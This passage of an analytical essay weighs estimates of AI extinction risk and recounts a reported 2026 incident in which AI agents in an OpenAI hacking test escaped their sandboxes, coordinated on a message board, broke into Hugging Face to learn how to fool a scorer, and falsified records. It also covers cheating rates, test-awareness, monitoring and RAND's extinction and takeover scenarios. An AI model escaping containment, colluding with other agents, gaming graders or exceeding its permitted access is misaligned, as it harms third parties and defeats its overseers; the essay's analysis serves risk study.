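A smaller 2025 survey helps to explain this. For *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field questioned 111 AI experts and found that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, on which Hinton's argument depends. Most agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but people can know how to build AI without having thought about how it might take over. A large number of such opinions shows that the worry is common in the field, but is much weaker evidence of whether the true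 probability is nearer 5 per cent or 0.5 per cent.

### Forecasting tournaments

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies how to improve predictions, tried to get more careful answers. Between June and October 2022 it ran a tournament with 169 people. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions, mostly on political and economic questions. The other 80 were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and exchanged reasons with other teams. The organisers paid for persuasive arguments, and for accuracy on questions whose answers would later be known.

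Extinction meant a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38 per cent among the superforecasters and 3 per cent among the AI specialists. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were about 2 and 12 per cent. Both groups' medians for extinction were far below Hinton's range, even though they covered a much longer period than his estimate.

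Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. The institute then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical to spend weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. The two groups agreed fairly well about what AI would do in the next few years, but disagreed about the longer term and about whether the burden of proof lay with those who expected disaster or those who expected the world to carry on.

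The institute's follow-up, published in September 2025, weakens the argument that the superforecasters' record should count for more. By then, some of the tournament's shorter-range questions had been resolved. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July of that year, so both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Across the tournament as a whole, the people who did best on the short-range questions were no more or less worried about extinction than everyone else, so we can't yet tell from the results whose long-range estimate to trust.

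Small estimates also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a related experiment with members of the public, the institute showed some participants examples of very rare events, with their odds, before asking about extinction. Their median answer fell from a few per cent to less than one in a million. Many people seem to say "1 per cent" or "5 per cent" when they mean "unlikely".

The institute has since turned to questions whose answers it can check sooner. In 2025 it set up a panel of more than 300 experts, who answer monthly questions about measurable developments in AI. In the first results, that November, the typical expert gave a 23 per cent chance that AI would progress very rapidly by 2030. This is relevant to how soon Hinton's scenario could begin, but not to whether it would lead to extinction.

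### Multiplying the steps

Another method is to break the catastrophe into steps and estimate each one. For AI to kill everyone, the steps might be:

1. Developers build AI that is more capable than people.
2. They let it act in the world with little supervision.
3. It pursues goals that conflict with what people want.
4. People fail to notice or correct this in time.
5. The loss of control ends in everyone's death.

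Each number has to be the chance of that step *given that the earlier ones have happened*. The chance of the whole sequence is then the product:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5$$

If every step has a chance of 0.4, the result is about 1 per cent. At 0.6 it is about 8 per cent, and at 0.8 about 33 per cent. Someone who thinks each step is fairly likely can therefore reach an estimate 32 times as high as someone who thinks each is a little less likely than not, though both may be reasonable about every step.

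The result also depends heavily on which event is being estimated. If each step has a probability of 0.6, the first four steps, which amount to a takeover, have a combined probability of 13 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for all five. Someone who agrees with researchers at the American institute RAND that killing every human would be extremely hard will give the fifth step a much lower probability, which widens the gap.

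The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a well-known estimate of this kind in 2021, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He gave six steps probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 5 per cent by 2070. A year later he had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent, which suggests the original was not very firm. But because he had published a probability for each step, critics could say which one they rejected, which they can't do with Hinton's figure.

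The method can easily produce a number that is too low. A list of steps describes only one route to disaster, so the chances of any other routes have to be added. People also tend to forget that the probability of each step depends on the earlier ones having happened. For example, if AI has already gone wrong without anyone noticing, later safeguards are less likely to work than usual.

Being very unsure about AI can be a reason for a higher estimate. Suppose you can't decide whether the right probability for every step is 0.4 or 0.8. If you think each is equally likely to be right, you should average the results they give, 1 and 33 per cent, which gives 17 per cent. Using the average probability, 0.6, for every step would give only 8 per cent. The 17 per cent falls within Hinton's range, but it doesn't support his figure, because the inputs are invented.

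### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all these estimates. They make this case in a 2024 essay, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that anyone who wants other people to accept a probability has to justify it. An insurer can point to how often similar drivers have had accidents. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids using the laws of motion and the record of past impacts. For extinction caused by AI, there are no similar enough past cases and no theory from which to calculate the chance. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason why a government should defer to anyone's.

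They argue that a good forecasting record doesn't solve this, because skill at predicting common events may not carry over to rare ones. A forecaster who puts the chance of an event at 1 per cent when it is really one in 10,000 will look almost perfect for a very long time. They also worry that officials could justify nearly any restriction by multiplying a tiny, unreliable probability by an almost unlimited harm. And they say a democratic government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of a belief that reasonable citizens can reject.

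The blogger Scott Alexander had defended such probabilities a few months earlier, in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He pointed out that people constantly have to act on one-off events, and that a number expresses a belief more clearly than a word like "possible". When good forecasters give one-off political events a 20 per cent chance, about 20 per cent of those events happen. This record is a good answer to anyone who thinks that probabilities make sense only for repeated events, but it doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor, because the forecasters earned it mostly on questions settled within a year or so.

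A better reply is that governments still have to judge the risk of extinction even if they refuse to state a number. A government that does nothing about the risk is acting as if it were too small to be worth reducing, and has no more data to support that than Hinton has for 10 per cent.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no law should depend on whether the chance is 0.38 or 3 per cent, because nobody can tell. They advise choosing policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. Governments can follow that advice and still take the risk seriously and do a lot about it. But it counts against using Hinton's figure as the main reason for an expensive measure, such as a long halt to AI development.

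### Why the outcome won't settle it

It may seem that time will show whether Hinton was right. It won't, at least not for the number. The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{Brier score} = (f - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if there is no catastrophe | Score if there is one |
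| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

If there is no catastrophe, a forecast of zero gets the best score, and Hinton's 10 per cent is worse by only 0.01. But even if Hinton is exactly right, there is a 90 per cent chance of no catastrophe. Someone who starts out thinking that 0 and 10 per cent are equally likely to be the true figure should therefore favour zero by only 53 to 47 after the whole period has passed safely.

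Brier scores become useful when averaged over many forecasts. The Olympiad question, on which the superforecasters scored 0.95 and the specialists 0.84, proves little by itself. Over a hundred similar events, a true chance of 10 per cent would produce about ten disasters and a true chance of 1 per cent about one, so the scores would show which forecasters were more accurate. But extinction can happen only once, and if it did, nobody would be alive to score the forecasts that had ruled it out.

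### "Not grounded on science"

If Huang meant that nobody has measured the chance of an AI catastrophe, he is right. Hinton had said much the same on CNN six weeks earlier, as Scribner noted when he reported Huang's remark. The surveys and tournaments don't measure it either, because they collect other people's judgements, which range from well under 1 per cent to more than 20 per cent.

Huang's criticism is weaker if he meant that the danger has no rational support. The argument that a capable agent would benefit from more control doesn't depend on the 10 to 20 per cent figure, and people can examine it step by step. A guess by someone who understands the technology is also some evidence, though weaker than a measurement. In early 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi thought there was a "remote possibility" of a nuclear chain reaction. When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, he said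 10 per cent, which was also a guess. Rabi replied that 10 per cent isn't remote if you may die of it, and Fermi achieved the reaction less than four years later. One case doesn't show that such guesses are usually good, but dismissing this one for lack of data would have been a mistake.

The weakness of Hinton's evidence doesn't show that the risk is small. If his number has no basis, the true figure could be lower or higher than 10 per cent, and Huang needs a separate argument to show that it is lower. His own verdicts, "complete nonsense" in a July interview with Axios (2026) and the 0 per cent he gave CBS for 2030, aren't measurements either. A very low number for so short a period is easier to defend than Hinton's 10 per cent, but nobody has the certainty needed to put the risk at zero.

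### Would you get on the bus at 1 per cent?

Hinton's bus comparison doesn't depend on the exact number. If the chance of a fatal crash were 1 per cent, or even 0.1 per cent, sensible people would still wait for another bus, because the risk of dying on a normal journey is far below one in a million. A commuter who took two buses a day, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of crashing, would have a 39 per cent chance of being in a crash within 250 working days.

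The bus comparison works so well because people give up almost nothing by refusing a bus. But patients accept a risk of around 1 per cent of dying in heart surgery because going without the operation is worse. Whether a 1 per cent risk from AI is acceptable depends on what people would give up to avoid it and how much of the risk they would actually avoid.

Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose a safety measure delays advanced AI by a year and removes a tenth of the extinction risk. About 60 million people die each year, and suppose that AI would have prevented 5 per cent of those deaths, so that the delay costs three million lives. With about eight billion people alive, the comparison looks like this:

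| True chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected deaths the measure prevents | Deaths caused by the delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 800 million | 80 million | 3 million |
| 1% | 80 million | 8 million | 3 million |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 0.8 million | 3 million |

The measure is clearly worthwhile if the risk is 10 per cent and still worthwhile at 1 per cent, but not at 0.1 per cent. The break-even point is about 0.4 per cent, though it depends on the assumptions. Counting the future generations who would never be born would make the measure worthwhile at much lower risks, while a measure that removed only a hundredth of the risk would not be worthwhile even at 1 per cent.

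So Hinton's conclusion could still hold if his figure is ten times too high, but perhaps not if it is a hundred times too high. If the risk were 0.1 per cent, a year's delay would need some other justification. Less demanding precautions would still be worthwhile, such as the outside safety audits that Huang told Klein he supports, which take far less than a year.

The comparison also makes AI look better than it should, because a passenger who dislikes the odds can stay off the bus, while nobody can opt out of an AI catastrophe. Billions of people have no say in whether companies build the technology.

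## What has been observed of AI systems escaping control

Huang told Klein that neither science nor research supports Hinton's estimate. No observation could confirm a figure like 10 per cent, but researchers can observe whether AI agents break their instructions, how often, and whether developers notice. By the time of the interview, they had seen one very large case, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and several smaller ones.

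### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string of characters as proof. OpenAI ran the agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to find out what the models could do. It kept them in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access.

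The agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. The problems had started two months earlier.

| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared system |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
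| 4–8 July | Agents overload the shared system; OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face login credentials on the public internet |
| 11–12 July | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers and gain administrator-level access |
| 13–19 July | Agents break into part of OpenAI's own research network |
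| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and then to their link with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face knew about the attack several days before OpenAI did. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

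OpenAI then let in three outside investigators. Two came from METR, a research group that assesses the dangers of advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the message board and about 1,300 agent transcripts. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had intended all the agents to work alone.

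The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse it. They found several mistakes in its work and said they could not rule out that it had misled them. The main events are well documented, but some finer details of the agents' behaviour are less certain.

### Why the agents attacked

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had the test answers that early reports said they were trying to steal. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret string for any task. Some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the string. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check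 this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI had given some of them enough computing time to run for days.

The agents had instructions to use only the intended flaw. The reasoning they wrote out before acting shows that some recognised they were going too far. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Another paused because it had no permission to harm a real company, then resumed when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused, and one wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." But of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack took off, more than 90 per cent joined in.

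Some agents also falsified records of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, all of it in small trials. Whenever the agents explained why, the reason was to deceive the scorer rather than people. This is less sinister than hiding from their developers, although the same technique could be used for either.

Hinton claims that agents will seek control and try to stay in operation, and the incident supports only the first half of that claim. The agents accumulated credentials and access, and OpenAI found that some stopped working on their own tasks to gather whatever might be useful to the group. But they showed little concern for their own survival. Several volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, and some crashed or ended their own runs to get information for the others.

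### Damage and repairs

The damage was small compared with the access the agents gained. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no sign of tampering with the models the public downloads. OpenAI later said that its agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, taken full control of one, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. It said its own customers' data was unaffected.

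Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the agents also got into four accounts on four outside services. Hugging Face logged about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, pointed out that whenever the agents issued a destructive command to its cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result. This suggests they were trying not to break anything, and is one reason the damage was limited.

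Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI shut down the research model and restricted access to it, tightened its sandboxes and paused some training of its newest models. It now requires automated monitoring of the agents' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with software tools. Staff are expected to halt the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. When OpenAI published its account on 26 August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

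### Human error or science fiction?

A TechCrunch article of 22 July blamed the attack on a human mistake at OpenAI. Bryan Cantrill, a software engineer who found Huang's answers to Klein very reasonable, agrees. In *Fool's Expertise* (2026), a post on his blog The Observation Deck, he calls the escape "a pedestrian failure of containment" and says people should ask cybersecurity experts about it, not AI pioneers like Hinton.

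Heidy Khlaaf, who has audited the safety of systems like those used in nuclear plants, shares his view of the sandbox. She said it was never truly sealed, because the agents could connect to a service for downloading software. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, quotes her calling sandboxes "notoriously insecure". Nuclear plant operators often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet.

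OpenAI's findings are even stronger evidence of human error. The company had software that monitors agents' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later ran the current version on the records and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's users get. Some staff had seen the warning signs in May, but the people in charge of the response in July did not know how significant those signs were.

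Hinton, by contrast, told the Guardian that people had until recently laughed off the idea of AI agents going rogue and communicating with each other as science fiction. Constantin quotes him as saying, "And it's all happened."

These two readings are compatible. Poor isolation explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them then attacked a company unrelated to their task. OpenAI didn't ask for that, and its engineers had to investigate to find out why it had happened. They attribute it to training that had rewarded some earlier cheating, and to models trained to cooperate in some settings starting to cooperate in others. This is much the kind of error Hinton has in mind when he says that developers don't write a network's behaviour directly.

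Still, "all" is an exaggeration. OpenAI could turn the agents off, unlike the people in the science fiction version. The agents were also taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards and, in many cases, no legitimate way to pass. An agent booking hotels or summarising documents works under very different conditions, so the attack is little evidence of how often such an agent would misbehave.

### Other escapes

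The July case is harder to treat as bad luck because there have been others. An OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. The day before it admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that it had shut down another internal model after finding that it had escaped its sandbox. Anthropic had announced a similar case in April, in which one of its researchers was having lunch in a park when he received an email from a model that should not have been able to send one.

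In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported an incident in one of its own hacking tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), agents took "sustained action against real people" that went beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and had resumed most of its work by 1 October.

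AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so containment did not fail in the same way here. The agents misused access they were allowed to have, and a better sandbox could have prevented this only by making the test less realistic. Researchers make a similar point about the July attack in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), saying that better security alone won't prevent more incidents as agents become more capable.

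### How often models break the rules

Incidents show that something can happen but not how often. Testers measure the rate by putting a model through many scenarios in which it could misbehave and counting how often it does.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened, and recorded whether the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Help Net Security, a cybersecurity news site, reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model did so in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for the older Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the new model's risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings as low.

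Gray Swan, a security company, compared models from several developers. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which it launched in early December 2026, it measured how often agents cheated on their tasks across 25 scenarios. These are five of its results:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
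| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating on a task is much less serious than breaking into another company, but the July attack began with agents trying to cheat. The worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best, which is encouraging in one respect because it shows that capable AI does not have to misbehave at the higher rates. The model that cheated least came from OpenAI, less than five months after the attack.

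Even the low rates matter when a company runs many agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands in July. If 10,000 agents each had a 0.8 per cent chance of cheating, about 80 would cheat, and at 3.1 per cent, about 310 would. One agent started the message board through which hundreds of others joined the attack. However, testers choose scenarios that are likely to make a model misbehave, and most real tasks are far less likely to do so.

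### When a model suspects a test

The low rates would be more reassuring if models behaved the same way when nobody was testing them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test, and acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. When AISI tested a version of the model before its release, the model considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

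An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model suspects a test 96 per cent of the time and always behaves well when it does, but breaks the rules half of the time when it doesn't. Testers would see it break the rules in only 2 per cent of cases:

$$0.96 \times 0 + 0.04 \times 0.5 = 0.02$$

If the model never treated real use as a possible test, it would break the rules 50 per cent of the time, 25 times as often as in the tests.

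Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 is like this. A model can mention that it may be in a test and still act as it otherwise would have. Tests could also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks a scenario is fake may take risks it would avoid if real people could get hurt. The 96 per cent figure makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence than it used to be, but it doesn't show that the model is hiding bad behaviour.

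An alternative to relying on tests is to monitor agents while they work, and OpenAI's analysis suggests that this would have worked in July. Monitoring worked on the July records because the agents wrote down their plans so openly. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), AISI researchers report that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has already fallen behind what AI can do.

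### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the best public attempt to weigh evidence of this kind. The company argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that it had failed to notice. It also listed several ways it could be wrong. For example, models might recognise tests more often than it believed, or their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grew larger.

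In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

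The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block publication, which is a reason to be cautious about any favourable verdict, but the review was quite critical and Anthropic removed nothing from it.

This review supports Huang's view of present AI, since independent experts who worry about AI catastrophe looked at some of the most capable models in the world and thought the risk was low. But Hinton could cite it too, because that conclusion depends on limits that developers are working hard to remove. In early November, METR reviewed a different part of the same report, with much more access to Anthropic's data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have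 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research and development.

### From a breach to a takeover

Some observers told Booth that the Hugging Face attack was the first real loss of control over AI. Whether it was depends on the definition. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts use the term for situations in which AI operates outside anyone's control, with little or no prospect of regaining control. They judged that AI systems at the time showed early signs of the necessary abilities but fell well short of the level required. They also noted that experts disagree widely about how likely such a loss of control is.

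The July attack doesn't meet that definition. To take over, AI systems would have to keep themselves running while people were trying to stop them, and these agents never came close to doing that. OpenAI began stopping the test runs as soon as it understood what was happening. The agents also depended on OpenAI's computers, and activity against Hugging Face had already dropped sharply by 12 July, partly because many of the runs had ended. But the attack did show that the ability to switch a system off is useless until somebody notices a reason to do it, which in this case took 11 days from the creation of the new message board.

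One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last one we get. How far it should change someone's estimate of the risk depends on how surprising it would have been if AI were never going to take over. In terms of odds, the rule is:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{attack} \mid \text{takeover ahead})}{P(\text{attack} \mid \text{no takeover ahead})}$$

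Suppose you think an attack like this was 90 per cent likely if AI will eventually take over, and 60 per cent likely if it won't, because careless testing of hacking agents was bound to go wrong sooner or later. The fraction is then 1.5, which should raise a 10 per cent estimate of the chance of a takeover to about 14 per cent, and a 1 per cent estimate to about 1.5 per cent. If you think the attack was ten times as likely if AI will take over, a 1 per cent estimate should rise to about 9 per cent.

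Two people can therefore agree on everything that happened in July, both become more worried and still disagree by a factor of ten. Neither the attack nor the tests can show that 10 per cent was the right starting estimate. But anyone who starts at exactly zero will stay there whatever the evidence, because zero multiplied by any number is zero.

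## Whether an AI could kill everyone

An AI that had escaped human control and wanted everyone dead would still need a way to kill about eight billion people spread across every continent. In May 2025 three researchers at RAND, which is best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether any AI could do this.

### RAND's three scenarios

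In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, lead researcher Michael Vermeer says that he and his colleagues, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, were sceptical of AI doom when they began the project. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

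They counted only complete extinction, which is a very high bar. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. If 5,000 were enough, a disaster could kill all but one person in 1.6 million and humanity might still recover. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis hard to disprove, because even a scenario with a one in five chance of killing everyone would not be conclusive.

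The researchers looked at nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate.

**Nuclear war.** An AI might start a nuclear war if a government gave it a role in launch decisions, if it deceived the people who make those decisions, or if it gained control of the weapons itself. The researchers found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction, even if the AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. The explosions could not reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

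**Disease.** Vermeer calls disease a plausible extinction threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but the researchers thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle is that communities would isolate themselves. If only one person in a thousand avoided infection, eight million would survive however deadly the disease was, and the AI would have to find and kill them. The researchers could not tell whether this was a likely route to extinction but said they "cannot rule out the possibility", as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

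**Heating the climate.** Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, could make the planet uninhabitable, whereas people could survive ordinary global warming by moving towards the poles. The researchers called this a "true extinction threat" and a possible disproof of their hypothesis. But they were unsure what AI would contribute, since somebody would have to run an enormous chemical industry without anyone noticing its purpose.

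The researchers assessed the three methods separately but acknowledged that an attacker might combine them, and that a small surviving population could die out in the next natural disaster. Their verdicts therefore probably understate the danger a little.

### What the AI would need

According to RAND, an AI would need all four of these to succeed:

1. the objective of causing human extinction
2. control over physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
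3. the ability to keep running without people to maintain it
4. the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid being stopped

Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

The third is probably the hardest to achieve soon. Data centres need electricity, repairs and new chips, all of which depend on millions of workers. An AI that killed those workers before it could replace them would soon shut down, probably before it had killed the last survivors. Hinton seems to accept this, since he said AIs may have no use for people once something else keeps the power stations running.

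Robots could eventually do the physical work instead of people. A separate RAND paper on robotics warns that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from acting for a hostile AI. But replacing every worker from the copper mine to the chip factory would take far more than a software update. This is a problem for Hinton's Newsnight estimate of a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within about ten years. An AI could conceivably take control in that time while people still did the physical work, but it is much harder to see how it could do without them so soon.

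Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics, all of which would help whether or not AI is the threat. He also supports AI safety research, because it would reduce smaller, more certain harms as well. He opposes shutting AI development down, arguing that people care a great deal about its benefits and should not give them up to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe".

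The advice against a shutdown doesn't follow from the study. Whether the benefits are worth the risk depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is, and the researchers estimated only how difficult it would be to cause.

### Is Hinton the right kind of expert?

Bryan Cantrill, the software engineer who found Huang's answers to Klein reasonable, recommends the RAND study as a better guide than Hinton. Klein kept asking how Huang could disagree with an AI pioneer. Cantrill argues on The Observation Deck that Huang should have replied that Hinton was speaking far outside his field.

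Cantrill thinks catastrophes have long chains of causes that span several fields, and someone who understands one link may not understand the others. American air-crash investigators deal with this by sending a team of specialists in different subjects. By the same reasoning, people who fear that AI will create a new pathogen should ask experts in making viruses, and people who fear it will launch nuclear weapons should ask those who have spent decades preventing accidental launches. Cantrill calls authority that is carried over from one field into another "Fool's Expertise".

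Hinton has no special knowledge of epidemics or nuclear command systems, which is a good reason not to defer to him on whether everyone would die. But Huang has none either, and his career designing chips doesn't make him any better qualified to put the risk at zero.

RAND's researchers did roughly what Cantrill recommends. They consulted 11 of the institute's own specialists: six in biotechnology, two in nuclear weapons, two in risk analysis and one in climate change. They left out AI experts to avoid predicting how AI would develop. They worked out what capabilities an AI would need and left open whether any AI will ever have them.

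Cantrill presents this as a strength. It did keep speculation about superintelligence out of the study, but it also left a gap in the chain. An air-crash investigation would normally include people who understand the aircraft. Hinton has studied neural networks for five decades, which is relevant to whether training could give an AI a dangerous objective and how good it could become at planning and persuasion. Knowing how networks learn doesn't make him good at predicting when they will learn something, but his opinion on these questions should count for more than a virologist's.

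Specialists can also rule out a particular plan more easily than they can show that no plan would work. A biologist could rule one out by proving a single step impossible, because every step has to work. But an AI would need only one plan that worked, and that plan might not be among the three that RAND studied.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that campaigns for more attention to such dangers, makes this objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It says that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would restrict itself to these three fields. A reader replied that even a superhuman AI would have limited tools, and that the group should have given an example of another method. That request is reasonable because even a very clever AI would face physical constraints. Factories take time to build, and people on remote islands are hard to reach. A weak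 chess player can be sure of losing to a champion without knowing which moves will do it, but chess has no such constraints.

### Taking control first

The Observatory objects, more convincingly, that an AI wouldn't have to start by killing everyone. In May 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method, however slow.

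If this is right, some of the obstacles RAND identified become much smaller. The researchers argued that nobody could make the planet too hot for humans to survive by accident, because an operation that large would have to be hidden. But an AI would need to hide what it was doing only while people could still stop it. It could also keep people alive to maintain its machines until it had robots to do the work.

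The Dutch example shows that taking over a country can require far less killing than wiping out its population. It is less useful for predicting how people would respond to AI, because the Dutch could expect most of their people to survive surrender. People who believed that surrender meant extinction would have more reason to keep fighting. Even after winning, an AI would still need a motive to kill people who no longer threatened it.

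RAND can't be blamed for leaving out takeover, since it chose to study extinction. It addresses loss of control in another report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which advises governments and developers on preparing for it. But the extinction study is less reassuring if an AI could take control first, because the difficulty of killing eight billion people who are free to resist would no longer be the main protection.

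### How much AI helps in a biology laboratory

People could also use AI to cause a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad routes that experts worry about, which are people turning powerful AI into a weapon and people losing control of it. Biology matters to both, because an AI without robots would need people to do its laboratory work, and those people might need its help.

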